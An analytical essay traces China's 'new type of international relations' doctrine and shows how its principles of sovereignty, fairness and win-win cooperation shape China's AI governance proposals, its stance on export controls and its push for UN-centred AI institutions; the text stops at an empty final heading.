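# China's "new type of international relations" doctrine and its proposals for global AI governance

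## What the doctrine says and where it came from

The "new type of international relations" (新型国际关系) is China's official doctrine on how states should treat one another. President Xi Jinping introduced it in 2013, and since 2017 Chinese officials have summarized it as mutual respect, fairness, justice and win-win cooperation. The doctrine covers foreign policy in general and predates China's diplomacy on artificial intelligence, but Chinese officials use its vocabulary in their AI proposals. These include the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body whose founding agreement governments signed in July 2026.

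### From an offer to Washington to a doctrine for all states

The phrase began as an offer to the United States. In May 2010 Dai Bingguo, then China's senior diplomat, proposed to American officials that the two governments build a "new type of major power relations". Xi, then vice-president and expected to become China's leader, repeated the idea in the United States in February 2012. The argument was that a rising power and an established one need not go to war. In *Toward a New Model of Major-Country Relations*, a speech at the Brookings Institution in Washington, Foreign Minister Wang Yi listed three features of the proposed relationship: no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and win-win cooperation.

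American officials avoided endorsing the idea, mainly because of its call for "mutual respect". China wanted respect for its "core interests", and the Obama administration could not tell whether these covered only Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang or also the islands and waters that China disputes with Japan and Southeast Asian states. Officials also suspected that agreeing would amount to recognising China as an equal and would lower the standing of American allies. An official Chinese essay of July 2012 did little to reassure them. In it, Cui Tiankai, then vice foreign minister, and Pang Hanzhao called American conduct on China's core interests "unsatisfactory" and described China as the victim of its neighbourhood's quarrels. In *Out with the New, In with the Old*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Peter Mattis (2013) took their message to be that the United States should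 accommodate China's rise and expect no concessions in return.

On 23 March 2013, during his first foreign trip as president, Xi extended the offer to all countries. In *Follow the Trend of the Times and Promote Peace and Development*, a speech to students in Moscow, he called on them to build "a new type of international relations featuring cooperation and mutual benefit" (Xi, 2013). Translators now render the Chinese phrase for "cooperation and mutual benefit" (合作共赢) as "win-win cooperation". The speech also covered respect and fairness, which were not yet part of the formula. Xi said that countries of every size are equal, that outsiders should not interfere in a state's internal affairs, and that only the wearer of the shoes knows whether they fit. He also promised that China and Russia would support each other on their core interests. Qu Xing, a scholar at the foreign ministry's think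 tank, later explained that the great-power version was now one subordinate part of the larger doctrine.

In November 2014 Xi made the idea binding on China's own diplomats in a speech to the Central Conference on Work Relating to Foreign Affairs, the Communist Party's highest-level meeting on foreign policy. Xinhua (2014), the state news agency, listed a new type of international relations "with win-win cooperation at its heart" first among that year's new diplomatic ideas. Michael Swaine, in *Xi Jinping’s Address to the Central Conference*, called the speech the fullest expression so far of a more activist and security-minded diplomacy.

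The formula stayed short for another three years. In a January 2017 white paper on Asia-Pacific security, Beijing still wanted relations "centered on mutually beneficial cooperation". The longer version came with the Party Congress of October 2017. A few weeks later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used it in summing up Xi's trip to the Asia-Pacific summit, as "mutual respect, equity and justice, and win-win cooperation". In March 2018, Wang Yi presented the same formula as the vision of the Congress report, in answers that Beijing Review (2018) excerpted.

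Xi had already said most of the longer formula in Moscow. But mutual respect, which had put Washington off, now came first in the doctrine.

### What each component means

*A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, gives the plainest official definitions. In it, mutual respect means that a state should treat others sincerely and as equals, and should oppose power politics and bullying. The paper also says that states should respect each other's sovereignty and territorial integrity, core interests and "major concerns", and the development path and social system each people has chosen. A government that took this literally could not use sanctions or aid conditions to change how another country governs itself.

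Fairness and justice (also translated as "equity and justice") means that all countries have equal rights and opportunities to develop. The white paper contrasts it with "extreme materialism" and too much emphasis on competition, which gives little basis for judging actual policies. Wang Yi was more concrete in February 2025, when he said that a small number of countries should no longer monopolise international affairs (Beijing Review, 2025). The definition concerns fairness between states and does not address how a government treats its own citizens.

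Win-win cooperation allows a state to pursue its own interests as long as it also addresses the legitimate concerns of others and helps them develop. It excludes "the maximization of self-interest" and zero-sum bargaining. The State Council office also applies the idea to technology, objecting to "technological blockades" and decoupling, the deliberate cutting of economic ties.

Wang Yi explained what was meant to be new about the doctrine in *Toward a New Type of International Relations of Win-Win Cooperation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2015), a speech to a largely business audience in Beijing. He argued that traditional diplomacy often comes down to a choice between alliance and confrontation. China wanted to pursue "making partners without forming alliance" instead, and he counted partnerships with 75 countries and five regions or regional organisations. He presented China's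 proposal as an answer to three rival ideas: hegemonic stability, the theory that the world needs a single superpower to keep order; "universal values"; and global governance, which he described as the notion that nations should dilute their sovereignty and write common rules for the world. Ten years later Xi launched his own Global Governance Initiative, which adopted the term but made sovereignty its first principle.

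Most of this comes from the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China agreed on with India and Burma in 1954: mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, mutual non-aggression, non-interference in each other's internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) calls the Five Principles an "important cornerstone" of the new doctrine. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang Yi said in March 2024 that China would use the principles' seventieth anniversary to promote the doctrine.

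The later doctrine is more ambitious than the Five Principles, which weak, newly independent states wrote largely as a list of things that others should not do to them. The doctrine keeps those prohibitions and adds a positive programme of partnerships, shared development and reform of international institutions. This programme suits a country that has money to lend and can fill posts in those institutions.

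### The shared future and the four global initiatives

Chinese officials treat the doctrine as a means to a "community with a shared future", their name for a world of lasting peace, common security and common prosperity. The State Council office wrote in 2023 that the new type of international relations had "paved the way" for this community, and a text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents the community as the common goal in handling relations between states. Wang Yiwei (2017) reported in the China Daily article *Fairer world order the goal of diplomacy* that Xi mentioned the doctrine and the community together at the 2017 Congress.

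The community's English name has changed, but its Chinese name, which contains the word *mingyun* (fate or destiny), has not. The official translation in Moscow was "community of common destiny", and the foreign ministry still used that wording in the title of Xi (2015), *Towards a Community of Common Destiny and A New Future for Asia*. By the 2017 Congress report, excerpted in China Daily's *Xi Jinping lays out future direction of Party* (2017), it had become "a community with a shared future for mankind". In English, "destiny" suggests a course already fixed, which is an awkward message for a rising power to send its neighbours, while "future" leaves room for choice.

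China has since given the idea more prominence at home, writing it into the preamble of its constitution in 2018. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a Philadelphia think tank, notes in *Decoding China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the Party moved the chapter on the community from 60th of 61 in its recommendations for the plan to 24th of 62 in the final outline. Order matters a good deal in Chinese official documents, and the institute interprets the move as a sharp rise in priority.

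Starting in 2021, Xi launched four initiatives that link the doctrine's broad goal to day-to-day diplomacy. In the first, the Global Development Initiative, China promises to speed up work on the UN's development goals for 2030. In the second, the Global Security Initiative, it argues for security through dialogue and partnership instead of confrontation and alliances. In the third, the Global Civilization Initiative, it argues that no civilization or political model is superior to the rest.

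The newest is the Global Governance Initiative of September 2025, Xi's proposal for reforming international institutions in general. Its fullest statement is China's State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper of June 2026, which sets out five "core concepts":

1. Sovereign equality. Countries of any size are equally entitled to take part in global governance, to deliberate on it and to benefit from it.
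2. The international rule of law. States should apply international law to everyone alike, without double standards, and should write rules for new fields such as cyberspace, outer space and AI.
3. Multilateralism. All countries should consult on world affairs, with the United Nations at the centre, and should reject unilateral action and bloc politics.
4. A people-centred approach. Governance should raise living standards and security, above all by closing the gap between rich and poor countries.
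5. Real actions. Rich countries should deliver the aid and climate finance that they have promised, and developing countries should cooperate more with one another.

The white paper argues that the principles of the post-1945 system are sound but poorly carried out. It blames "a certain major power", a description that fits the United States, for leaving international organisations, cutting their funds and paralysing the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement. It also objects that developing countries remain underrepresented. It calls for reforming the system rather than demolishing or replacing it. The paper counts nearly 160 countries and international organisations as supporters of the initiative, though voicing support places no obligation on a government.

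The June 2026 paper relies more on the shared future and the four initiatives than on the phrase "new type of international relations", but the phrase is still in use. A month earlier, China and Russia put it in the title of a joint declaration. In Xinhua's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, the two governments count "a more just and reasonable system of global governance" as part of the new type of international relations. On that account, the Global Governance Initiative applies the doctrine to institutions.

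### The dispute over the doctrine

Sympathetic readers accept the doctrine's stated aim of offering an alternative to a world of alliances. Yan Xuetong and Sun Xuefeng of Tsinghua University in Beijing make a sober version of this case in *The Desired Global Order from Beijing’s Perspective*, an April 2026 commentary for RSIS, a research school in Singapore. They write that China wants a security order without military alliances, a political order in which no single standard decides whether a government is legitimate, and a return to open trade. They acknowledge that China wants open trade because it was among the main beneficiaries of the open economy that followed the Cold War. They also argue that China wants to reform the order it shares with the United States and, given the gap in material power, does not plan to replace Washington as leader in the foreseeable future.

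Dai Weilai (2026), a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, goes further and says that the doctrine's principles have become "a broad international consensus". His evidence is weak because it comes from polls by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster that also published his article.

Russia is the hard case for this reading. Wang Yi said in March 2026 that relations with Moscow embody "the essence" of the doctrine, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. OSW, a research centre in Warsaw, calls the relationship "a de facto alliance" that aims at an order centred on China. The declaration of May 2026 includes respect for the sovereignty and territorial integrity of all states, and Euromaidan Press' *Putin and Xi signed “multipolar world” declaration* objects that Russia is violating such principles in Ukraine. Yan and Sun quote Beijing's answer that the partnership involves no alliance,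 no confrontation and no third-party target. That may accurately describe the treaty obligations, but it does not explain why a state at war with its neighbour should serve as the model of mutual respect.

Other critics see the doctrine as a request, now addressed to the whole world, to accept China's core interests. Mattis argued this within weeks of the Moscow speech. He thought Xi's remarks on collective security were a small step forward for China, but that they relied on the League of Nations' view of sovereignty as absolute rather than the United Nations' view of it as conditional. He concluded that the doctrine was "a step backward" for the international community.

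China replies that sovereign equality is the first principle of the UN Charter, and the Charter's text supports this. Mattis's contrast is too simple, because the Charter protects domestic jurisdiction but also lets the Security Council override it. His point about core interests is stronger. In 2023 China's State Council Information Office asked that major countries respect "each other's core interests and major concerns", a duty that also applies to China. But each state defines its own core interests, so when two states claim the same reef, respecting both claims doesn't resolve the dispute. For the South China Sea, Wang proposed in 2015 that the countries directly concerned should talk, while China and its Southeast Asian neighbours together kept the peace. That excludes the United States and leaves each smaller claimant to deal with China on its own.

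A third complaint is that the doctrine is too vague to bind anyone. No official text says who decides whether a concern is "legitimate" or what happens to a state that maximises its self-interest. When Chinese diplomats began writing the shared-future phrase into UN resolutions in 2017, India, the United States and others objected that one country's political ideology had no place there. The June white paper also contains no major new financial commitments, whereas the United States paid heavily for the order it built after 1945, as the London institute Chatham House notes in *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026).

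The same institute thinks China uses this language to seek normative power, the ability to shape how others think about sovereignty, development and security. Manoj Kewalramani, in *China's Vision for World Order*, similarly calls China a "selective revisionist" that keeps the institutions but redefines their norms. Loose wording helps China do this, because many governments can endorse it for their own reasons. But the doctrine is quite definite on one point, sovereignty. Xi said in Moscow that matters within a country's sovereign rights should be managed "only by the government and people of that country", which rules out outside supervision without the government's consent.

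## How the principles become rules for AI

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Britain hosted its AI Safety Summit two weeks later. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is a short, non-binding statement of eleven clauses. It does not use the phrase "new type of international relations", but its preamble invokes "a community with a shared future for mankind". One clause calls for "mutual respect, equality, and mutual benefit", which is closer to the Five Principles of 1954 than to the formula of 2017. On the day of the launch, the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) described the document as part of China's effort to advance the shared future and its three existing global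 initiatives.

### The eleven clauses

The drafters did not sort their clauses by principle, but each part of the doctrine has a counterpart in the text.

| Principle | What the Initiative asks for |
|---|---|
| Mutual respect | Suppliers of AI respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". Nobody uses AI to intervene in another country's internal affairs or social system. |
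| Fairness and justice | All countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". Developing countries get a larger say in the rules. |
| Win-win cooperation | Countries share AI knowledge, release technology as open source and help developing countries catch up. |

The sovereignty clause is the firmest of these, and it is firmer in Chinese than in English. The Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理倡议* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also requires suppliers to accept the jurisdiction of the other country's law. A company that does so must answer to that country's regulators and courts, not just obey its rules from a distance.

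Elsewhere the Chinese wording is narrower. It opposes exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology to manipulate public opinion, a criticism aimed at whichever country is ahead, while the English opposes anyone's use of AI for that purpose. A parallel translation in *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024), a collection of Chinese commentaries, shows that the Chinese text also opposes "maliciously" obstructing other countries' AI. The official English omits "maliciously".

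The fairness clause includes the phrase "social system" because China expects other countries to exclude it on the basis of its own system. The same clause opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply. In the same collection, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies lists the "small circles" he thinks China has in mind, including AUKUS (the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States), the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, and a working group on AI and human rights.

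Five clauses draw little from the doctrine. Under these clauses, developers and regulators should test AI according to its level of risk, make it explainable, keep it under human control, protect privacy, avoid bias and set up ethical review.

The Oxford researcher Sihao Huang writes in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the testing and risk-management language matches American, British and EU proposals of the time. Much of the rest was already Chinese policy. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) lists a privacy law and rules on recommendation algorithms from 2021, rules on deepfakes from 2022 and on generative AI from 2023. Xi had asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI as early as 2018.

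Governments can use the same terms to mean different things, though. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out that Xi's usage extends to national security. A European regulator and a Chinese one could both endorse "secure and controllable" AI while only the Chinese regulator understood the phrase to have a political meaning.

### From the 2023 text to Xi's speech of 2026

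China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), published in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, has a milder tone. None of its thirteen points opposes exclusive groups, monopolies or coercive measures, though one calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The plan keeps respect for sovereignty and the UN as "main channel", but drops the duty of suppliers to obey local law. Most of it covers projects, including joint laboratories, shared datasets, common standards for computing power, and platforms on which countries recognise each other's safety assessments.

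In the plan, China asks for "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources", and so accepts that governments may withhold sensitive technology. The plan contains no test for deciding what is sensitive.

*China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026) describes the plan as a move from broad principles to practical cooperation. That is fair but incomplete. Listing grievances would have been a poor way to recruit partners for joint laboratories, yet China did not drop them. When a UN commission on science and technology asked for contributions in November 2025, China (2025) again submitted the 2023 Initiative, which contains those grievances.

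Xi brought the complaint back himself on 17 July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, offered four observations to the World AI Conference in Shanghai:

1. Countries should innovate openly, on the principle of "openness and win-win".
2. They should keep AI secure and under human control.
3. AI should not wear away the diversity of civilizations.
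4. Countries should practise true multilateralism and help the Global South with capacity-building.

They are in the same order as the four global initiatives: development, security, civilization and governance. On the same day, Chinese ministries released a plan with measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open source, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

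In the second observation, Xi accepted that AI is risky and that states need laws, monitoring and emergency systems to manage it. He then asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". By this argument, a security measure is illegitimate when a government treats ordinary technology as a threat and burdens other countries to reassure itself.

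Xi did not explain how to tell when a country is stretching the concept of security, and China's own concept is exceptionally broad. Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that China's data rules cover information that matters to "regime stability" and economic development. Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explaining the Initiative in the 2024 collection, wrote that AI governance should follow China's "overall national security concept". Washington's definition does not look unusually broad compared with China's.

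### Export controls as a test case

Chinese firms could legally rent Nvidia's best AI chips by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia until the US Commerce Department issued a new rule on 16 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, reports that the rule aims to stop this practice. It also requires exporters to obtain a licence before sending the most advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the rule restricts exports to data centres that sell "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia.

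The rule is hard to defend under the Initiative's English text. Washington acted alone and restricted the supply of computing power, and the clause against "unilateral coercive measures" has no exception for national security. The licence requirement also applies to countries like Brazil that are not the target, which is hard to reconcile with equal rights to develop AI.

Yet a right to develop AI does not include a right to buy another country's chips. The Initiative obliges no one to sell them and does not define "coercive". It also asks states to keep AI away from terrorists and asks major powers to be prudent about military AI, and some export controls would serve both aims. The text therefore leaves room for a narrow control, or for one ordered by the UN Security Council. The Chinese version leaves more room because it refers to malice, and American officials can say that they bear no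 malice and are protecting their country.

China's Commerce Ministry implicitly accepted that some export controls are legitimate when it accused Washington of abusing them. In its reply, quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry said Washington had "generalized the concept of national security, abused export controls". It also threatened countermeasures to protect China's own "sovereignty, security and development interests". Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen two days later, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open.

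China also has export controls. In December 2024, a day after Washington widened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chipmaking and defence. It later suspended the ban, and China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that the suspension runs until late November 2026. The ban was unilateral and named a single country, and although China can fairly call it retaliation, the Initiative has no exception for retaliation either.

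China's other control is harder to excuse that way. Since 2020, exporters have needed a licence for some AI technologies, including algorithms that recommend content based on users' data. China added these technologies to its export control list while the United States was pressing for a sale of TikTok's American business. China, like the United States, evidently thinks that a state may withhold valuable AI technology.

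### Cyber sovereignty and the censored chatbot

Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot in a country whose law bans criticism of the ruling party. Under the Initiative, the country may censor the chatbot, and the company has to block the forbidden answers or stay out of the market. China condemns suppliers that let the chatbot answer anyway and foreign governments that use it to stir up opposition.

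It is less clear whether any outside standard limits the local law. The Initiative calls for respect for "relevant international laws" and "the rights and interests of humanity", and it opposes bias on grounds of belief. A user in that country could cite these provisions, but there is nobody to hear the complaint, and the duty to obey local law has no exceptions.

This applies cyber sovereignty to AI. In December 2015, China listed respect for cyber sovereignty first among four principles for governing the internet, according to China Daily. China set out its legal view in a 2021 paper, which the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE) reproduces in *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*.

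China widened the claim in July 2026, days after Xi's speech. The Foreign Ministry's announcement, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), presents "digital sovereignty" as the successor to cyber sovereignty and as a step in carrying out the Global Governance Initiative. The paper itself, *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), adds that each country has the right to choose its own AI "technologies, products, and services" and that none should be "forced to take sides". It also holds that private-sector governance should not replace governance by states.

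The right to choose is useful to a government that wants Chinese AI despite American pressure to refuse it, and should be just as useful to one that wants to keep Chinese AI out. However, the paper also opposes "over-securitization", so Beijing could accept the right and still object to a government's stated reason for using it.

Human-rights critics object that all of these rights belong to governments. A citizen whose government censors gains nothing from digital sovereignty, and the local-law clause makes foreign companies help censor. The advocacy group Human Rights in China warns in a digital rights report (HRIC, 2026) that China is trying to shape the global rules for AI while political requirements increasingly enter the design of its own systems. Huang gives an earlier reason for distrust. In 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, which would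 have banned China's own practices.

Chinese writers answer that sovereignty protects the weak. Experts quoted in China Daily's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) say that digital sovereignty, together with inclusive development, can help close the AI divide. Lu argues that China's "people-oriented" approach draws on Western thinking about human rights but rejects its use as a weapon, and that AI should serve humanity's common welfare as well as individual rights. This answer has some merit, because a small country without an AI industry lives with decisions made by a few foreign companies that its citizens never voted for. But protection from foreign power does not address the objection, which concerns a government's power over its own people. A country can train engineers and build data centres to narrow the AI divide without banning questions about its rulers.

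The reverse case is a Chinese chatbot in a country with free speech. If its developer trained it to avoid or slant political subjects, it will keep doing so abroad unless someone retrains it. Few countries forbid a chatbot to decline a question, so the developer probably complies with local law. The clause against manipulating public opinion is a bigger problem for China, because a model that presents Beijing's view of Taiwan to foreign students as settled fact may well shift opinion. But the English text covers only the use of AI "for the purposes of" manipulation, and the developer can reply that its purpose was to obey Chinese law. The Initiative requires suppliers to follow the law of the country they sell to, but it has no rule for products already shaped by the law of the supplier's own country.

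### Does the doctrine guide the text?

Zhang Dongdong (2024), in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路*, argues that the development, security and civilization initiatives yield a distinct view of AI governance, built on common development, universal security and mutual learning, and that this view improves on Western ideas of putting oneself first. Xi's speech supports him on one point, since its outline follows the initiatives and it includes an observation about the diversity of civilizations that a concern for chips or safety would not have produced. Some of the procedural language also came from the initiatives. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which the Chinese central government published eight months before the AI Initiative, already called for AI rules based on "extensive consensus".

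However, China would have wanted most of the contested clauses even without the doctrine. It opposes chip controls because it is subject to them, and as a one-party state it wants other countries to respect its censorship. The timing is consistent with this. Qiao-Franco and van Beek date American limits on advanced chips for China's supercomputing laboratories to 2015, and find that China began calling for equal participation in AI and opposing exclusive blocs in about 2019. They attribute its AI diplomacy to its plans for growth at home and its fear of isolation. *Shaping AI's Future?*, which predates the Initiative, adds prestige as a motive and argues that China had a better chance of shaping the rules for AI, which were still unwritten, than it had with the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank.

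The clauses that could disadvantage China are better evidence. Accepting foreign jurisdiction exposes Chinese companies to European regulators, and open source gives competitors work they can use. These clauses are still compatible with self-interest, because a company that is behind can win users by giving its models away and use other people's open models to help it catch up. But a government acting on the principle would also allow access to open models from abroad. When China called for open source in October 2023, its internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to an editor's note to Huang's column.

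If China gave up a control because its own Initiative forbids it, that would be stronger evidence that the Initiative guides its policy. Beijing suspended its ban on mineral exports as part of a trade truce with Washington, so the suspension does not provide that evidence.

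## Why China wants AI governed through the United Nations

China's Global AI Governance Initiative ends by supporting discussions "within the United Nations framework" about creating an international institution to govern AI. China has since conducted much of its AI diplomacy through the UN, partly on principle and partly because this serves its interests.

### From equal states to a single forum

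China's argument starts from sovereign equality. If states are equals, none has to obey a rule that others wrote without it. A rule for the whole world therefore needs a forum where every state has a voice, and only the UN, with 193 members, comes close to that. In its June 2026 white paper, China's State Council Information Office adds the practical point that rules "receive extensive recognition and rest on solid legal ground" only when all countries take part equally. On this reasoning, neither the G7 (seven rich democracies) nor the OECD (mostly rich economies) has the standing to write AI rules for everyone else.

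Sovereign equality means that a G7 rule does not bind Brazil, but it doesn't stop the seven members from agreeing on rules for themselves. China's better point is that rich countries' rules reach other countries through their products. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes advanced chips and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China, which leaves many countries dependent on technology they do not fully control. These countries may have to accept the rules of their suppliers, whether Chinese or American, even if their governments never agreed to them.

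China also objects to "exclusive governing clubs", but not to small groups as such. The white paper praises BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, in both of which China is a leading member. One likely example of an exclusive club is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

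The UN also suits China's interests. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority, and their main bloc speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". China can also call for UN rules on AI at little legal risk, because none will bind it without its consent. The Assembly's resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations, and China can veto binding decisions in the Security Council. That veto is a large exception to sovereign equality. China supports more Council seats for developing countries, which would leave its own veto intact.

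### China's initiatives at the UN

On 23 October 2023, five days after Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, sent it to the Secretary-General. The UN circulated his letter as document A/78/565. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs placed the initiative under five agenda items, ranging from sustainable development to biological weapons. This put China's principles on the General Assembly's record without asking other states to accept them.

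On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, describes it as a Chinese-sponsored text that connects AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. The resolution passed by consensus, which means no government, including the Biden administration, insisted on a vote. The United States was still working through the Assembly then and had sponsored the body's first AI resolution that March. Capacity-building was a shrewd choice, since few governments would want to oppose help for poorer countries.

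In September 2024 China followed the resolution with its own programme, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. In its white paper, the State Council office reports that China has carried out the plan, and also mentions a "Digital South" project and "multiple" workshops and dialogues. The office counts 80,000 people trained under the Global Development Initiative as a whole, but gives no budget or number of trainees for the AI work. Without those figures, it is hard to judge how much help people have received.

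China and Zambia also chair a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal caucus that holds seminars and other events. Basu puts its membership at eighty countries and UN entities. He sees the group as a way for Beijing to increase its influence around the UN, but he doubts that it has won countries over to China's views. He writes that many developing countries attend the seminars and buy Chinese AI products but also see value in human-rights safeguards.

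### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, UN member states agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a broad set of commitments on digital cooperation that included creating two new AI bodies, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the details, which produced resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

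The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General selects candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can come from the same country or employer. Each year the panel summarises existing research in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to governments and other participants. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting.

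Basu writes that China increasingly believes it can control the UN, but Resolution 79/325 gives that belief little support. Its topics for the Dialogue include capacity gaps and open-source models, as China would wish, but also the protection of human rights. The resolution does not mention "sovereignty". When the Assembly adopted the text, Iraq's delegate raised the principle of sovereignty on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. He added that the group's "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations did not mean it had given up its priorities, which suggests that it had settled for less than it wanted.

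That adoption was by consensus, but the United States soon openly opposed the project. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, it was alone in rejecting "centralized control and global governance" of AI at a Security Council debate in September 2025, a day before the Dialogue's formal launch. On 12 February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of a Russian nominee. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia.

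The American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). Eight days later, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Both governments appeal to sovereignty. China treats the UN as a protection for its sovereignty because it expects to be asked for its consent, while the United States, which leads in the technology, sees a UN majority that might try to restrain it.

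The 117 votes were not an endorsement of China's doctrine. The European Union had welcomed the panel for its scientific independence and the Dialogue for the role it gave non-governmental participants, while China's delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Ambassador Jia Guide, who spoke for China in the session on AI divides, called the UN the "main channel" and defended digital sovereignty, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). China's position paper later that month defended it in much the same terms. The United States attended only at working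 level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, as Tanner and colleagues report.

The panel presented its first report at the same meeting. It found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. This supports China's complaint about American dominance, but China also has far more computing power than the countries it speaks for, which share the remaining 10%. The panel's chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their evidence.

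China could go further at its own conference in Shanghai ten days later. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (Beijing Review, 2026) calls for giving "prominence" to capacity-building and acting urgently on the "unfair distribution of power" in AI.

### Governments and everyone else

China also disagrees with many Western governments about who should take part. The internet developed under multistakeholder governance, in which governments advise but do not make the final decisions. Engineers write its technical standards in open working groups, and ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates its names and addresses. Basu writes that China distrusted this American-backed system from the 1990s but had little choice but to accept it. China has held its own forum, the World Internet Conference, every year since 2014, and it wants the UN to be the main channel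 for governing cyberspace.

Supporters of the multistakeholder model argue that companies understand the systems they build and that civil society can speak for people their governments ignore. At the Geneva Dialogue, the EU called the presence of all UN members and the involvement of all relevant stakeholders "equally important" (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

China responds that including companies mostly adds American participants. This argument has some merit. In July 2026, the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission that brings heads of state together with technology executives. Of the seven executives whom Tanner and colleagues name, six work for American companies. However, the argument does not explain why human-rights groups or universities should have less say.

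Beijing is open to participation by groups other than governments. In the 2023 Initiative, it welcomed companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals, and encouraged "active involvement from multiple stakeholders". It also supports the UN's Pact for the Future, to which the Global Digital Compact is annexed, and cites the Compact in its 2025 Action Plan. But China accepts this wider participation on the condition that governments make the decisions, as it does in its position paper on cyberspace.

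Resolution 79/325 comes close to this arrangement. Companies and campaigners may speak in the Dialogue's plenary, but in 2027 the chairs are to hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities.

The choice of participants affects the agenda. Before the Geneva meeting, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is China's favourite subject, so Beijing has a practical reason to want governments to set the priorities, whatever it believes about sovereignty.

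### Law, speed and weapons

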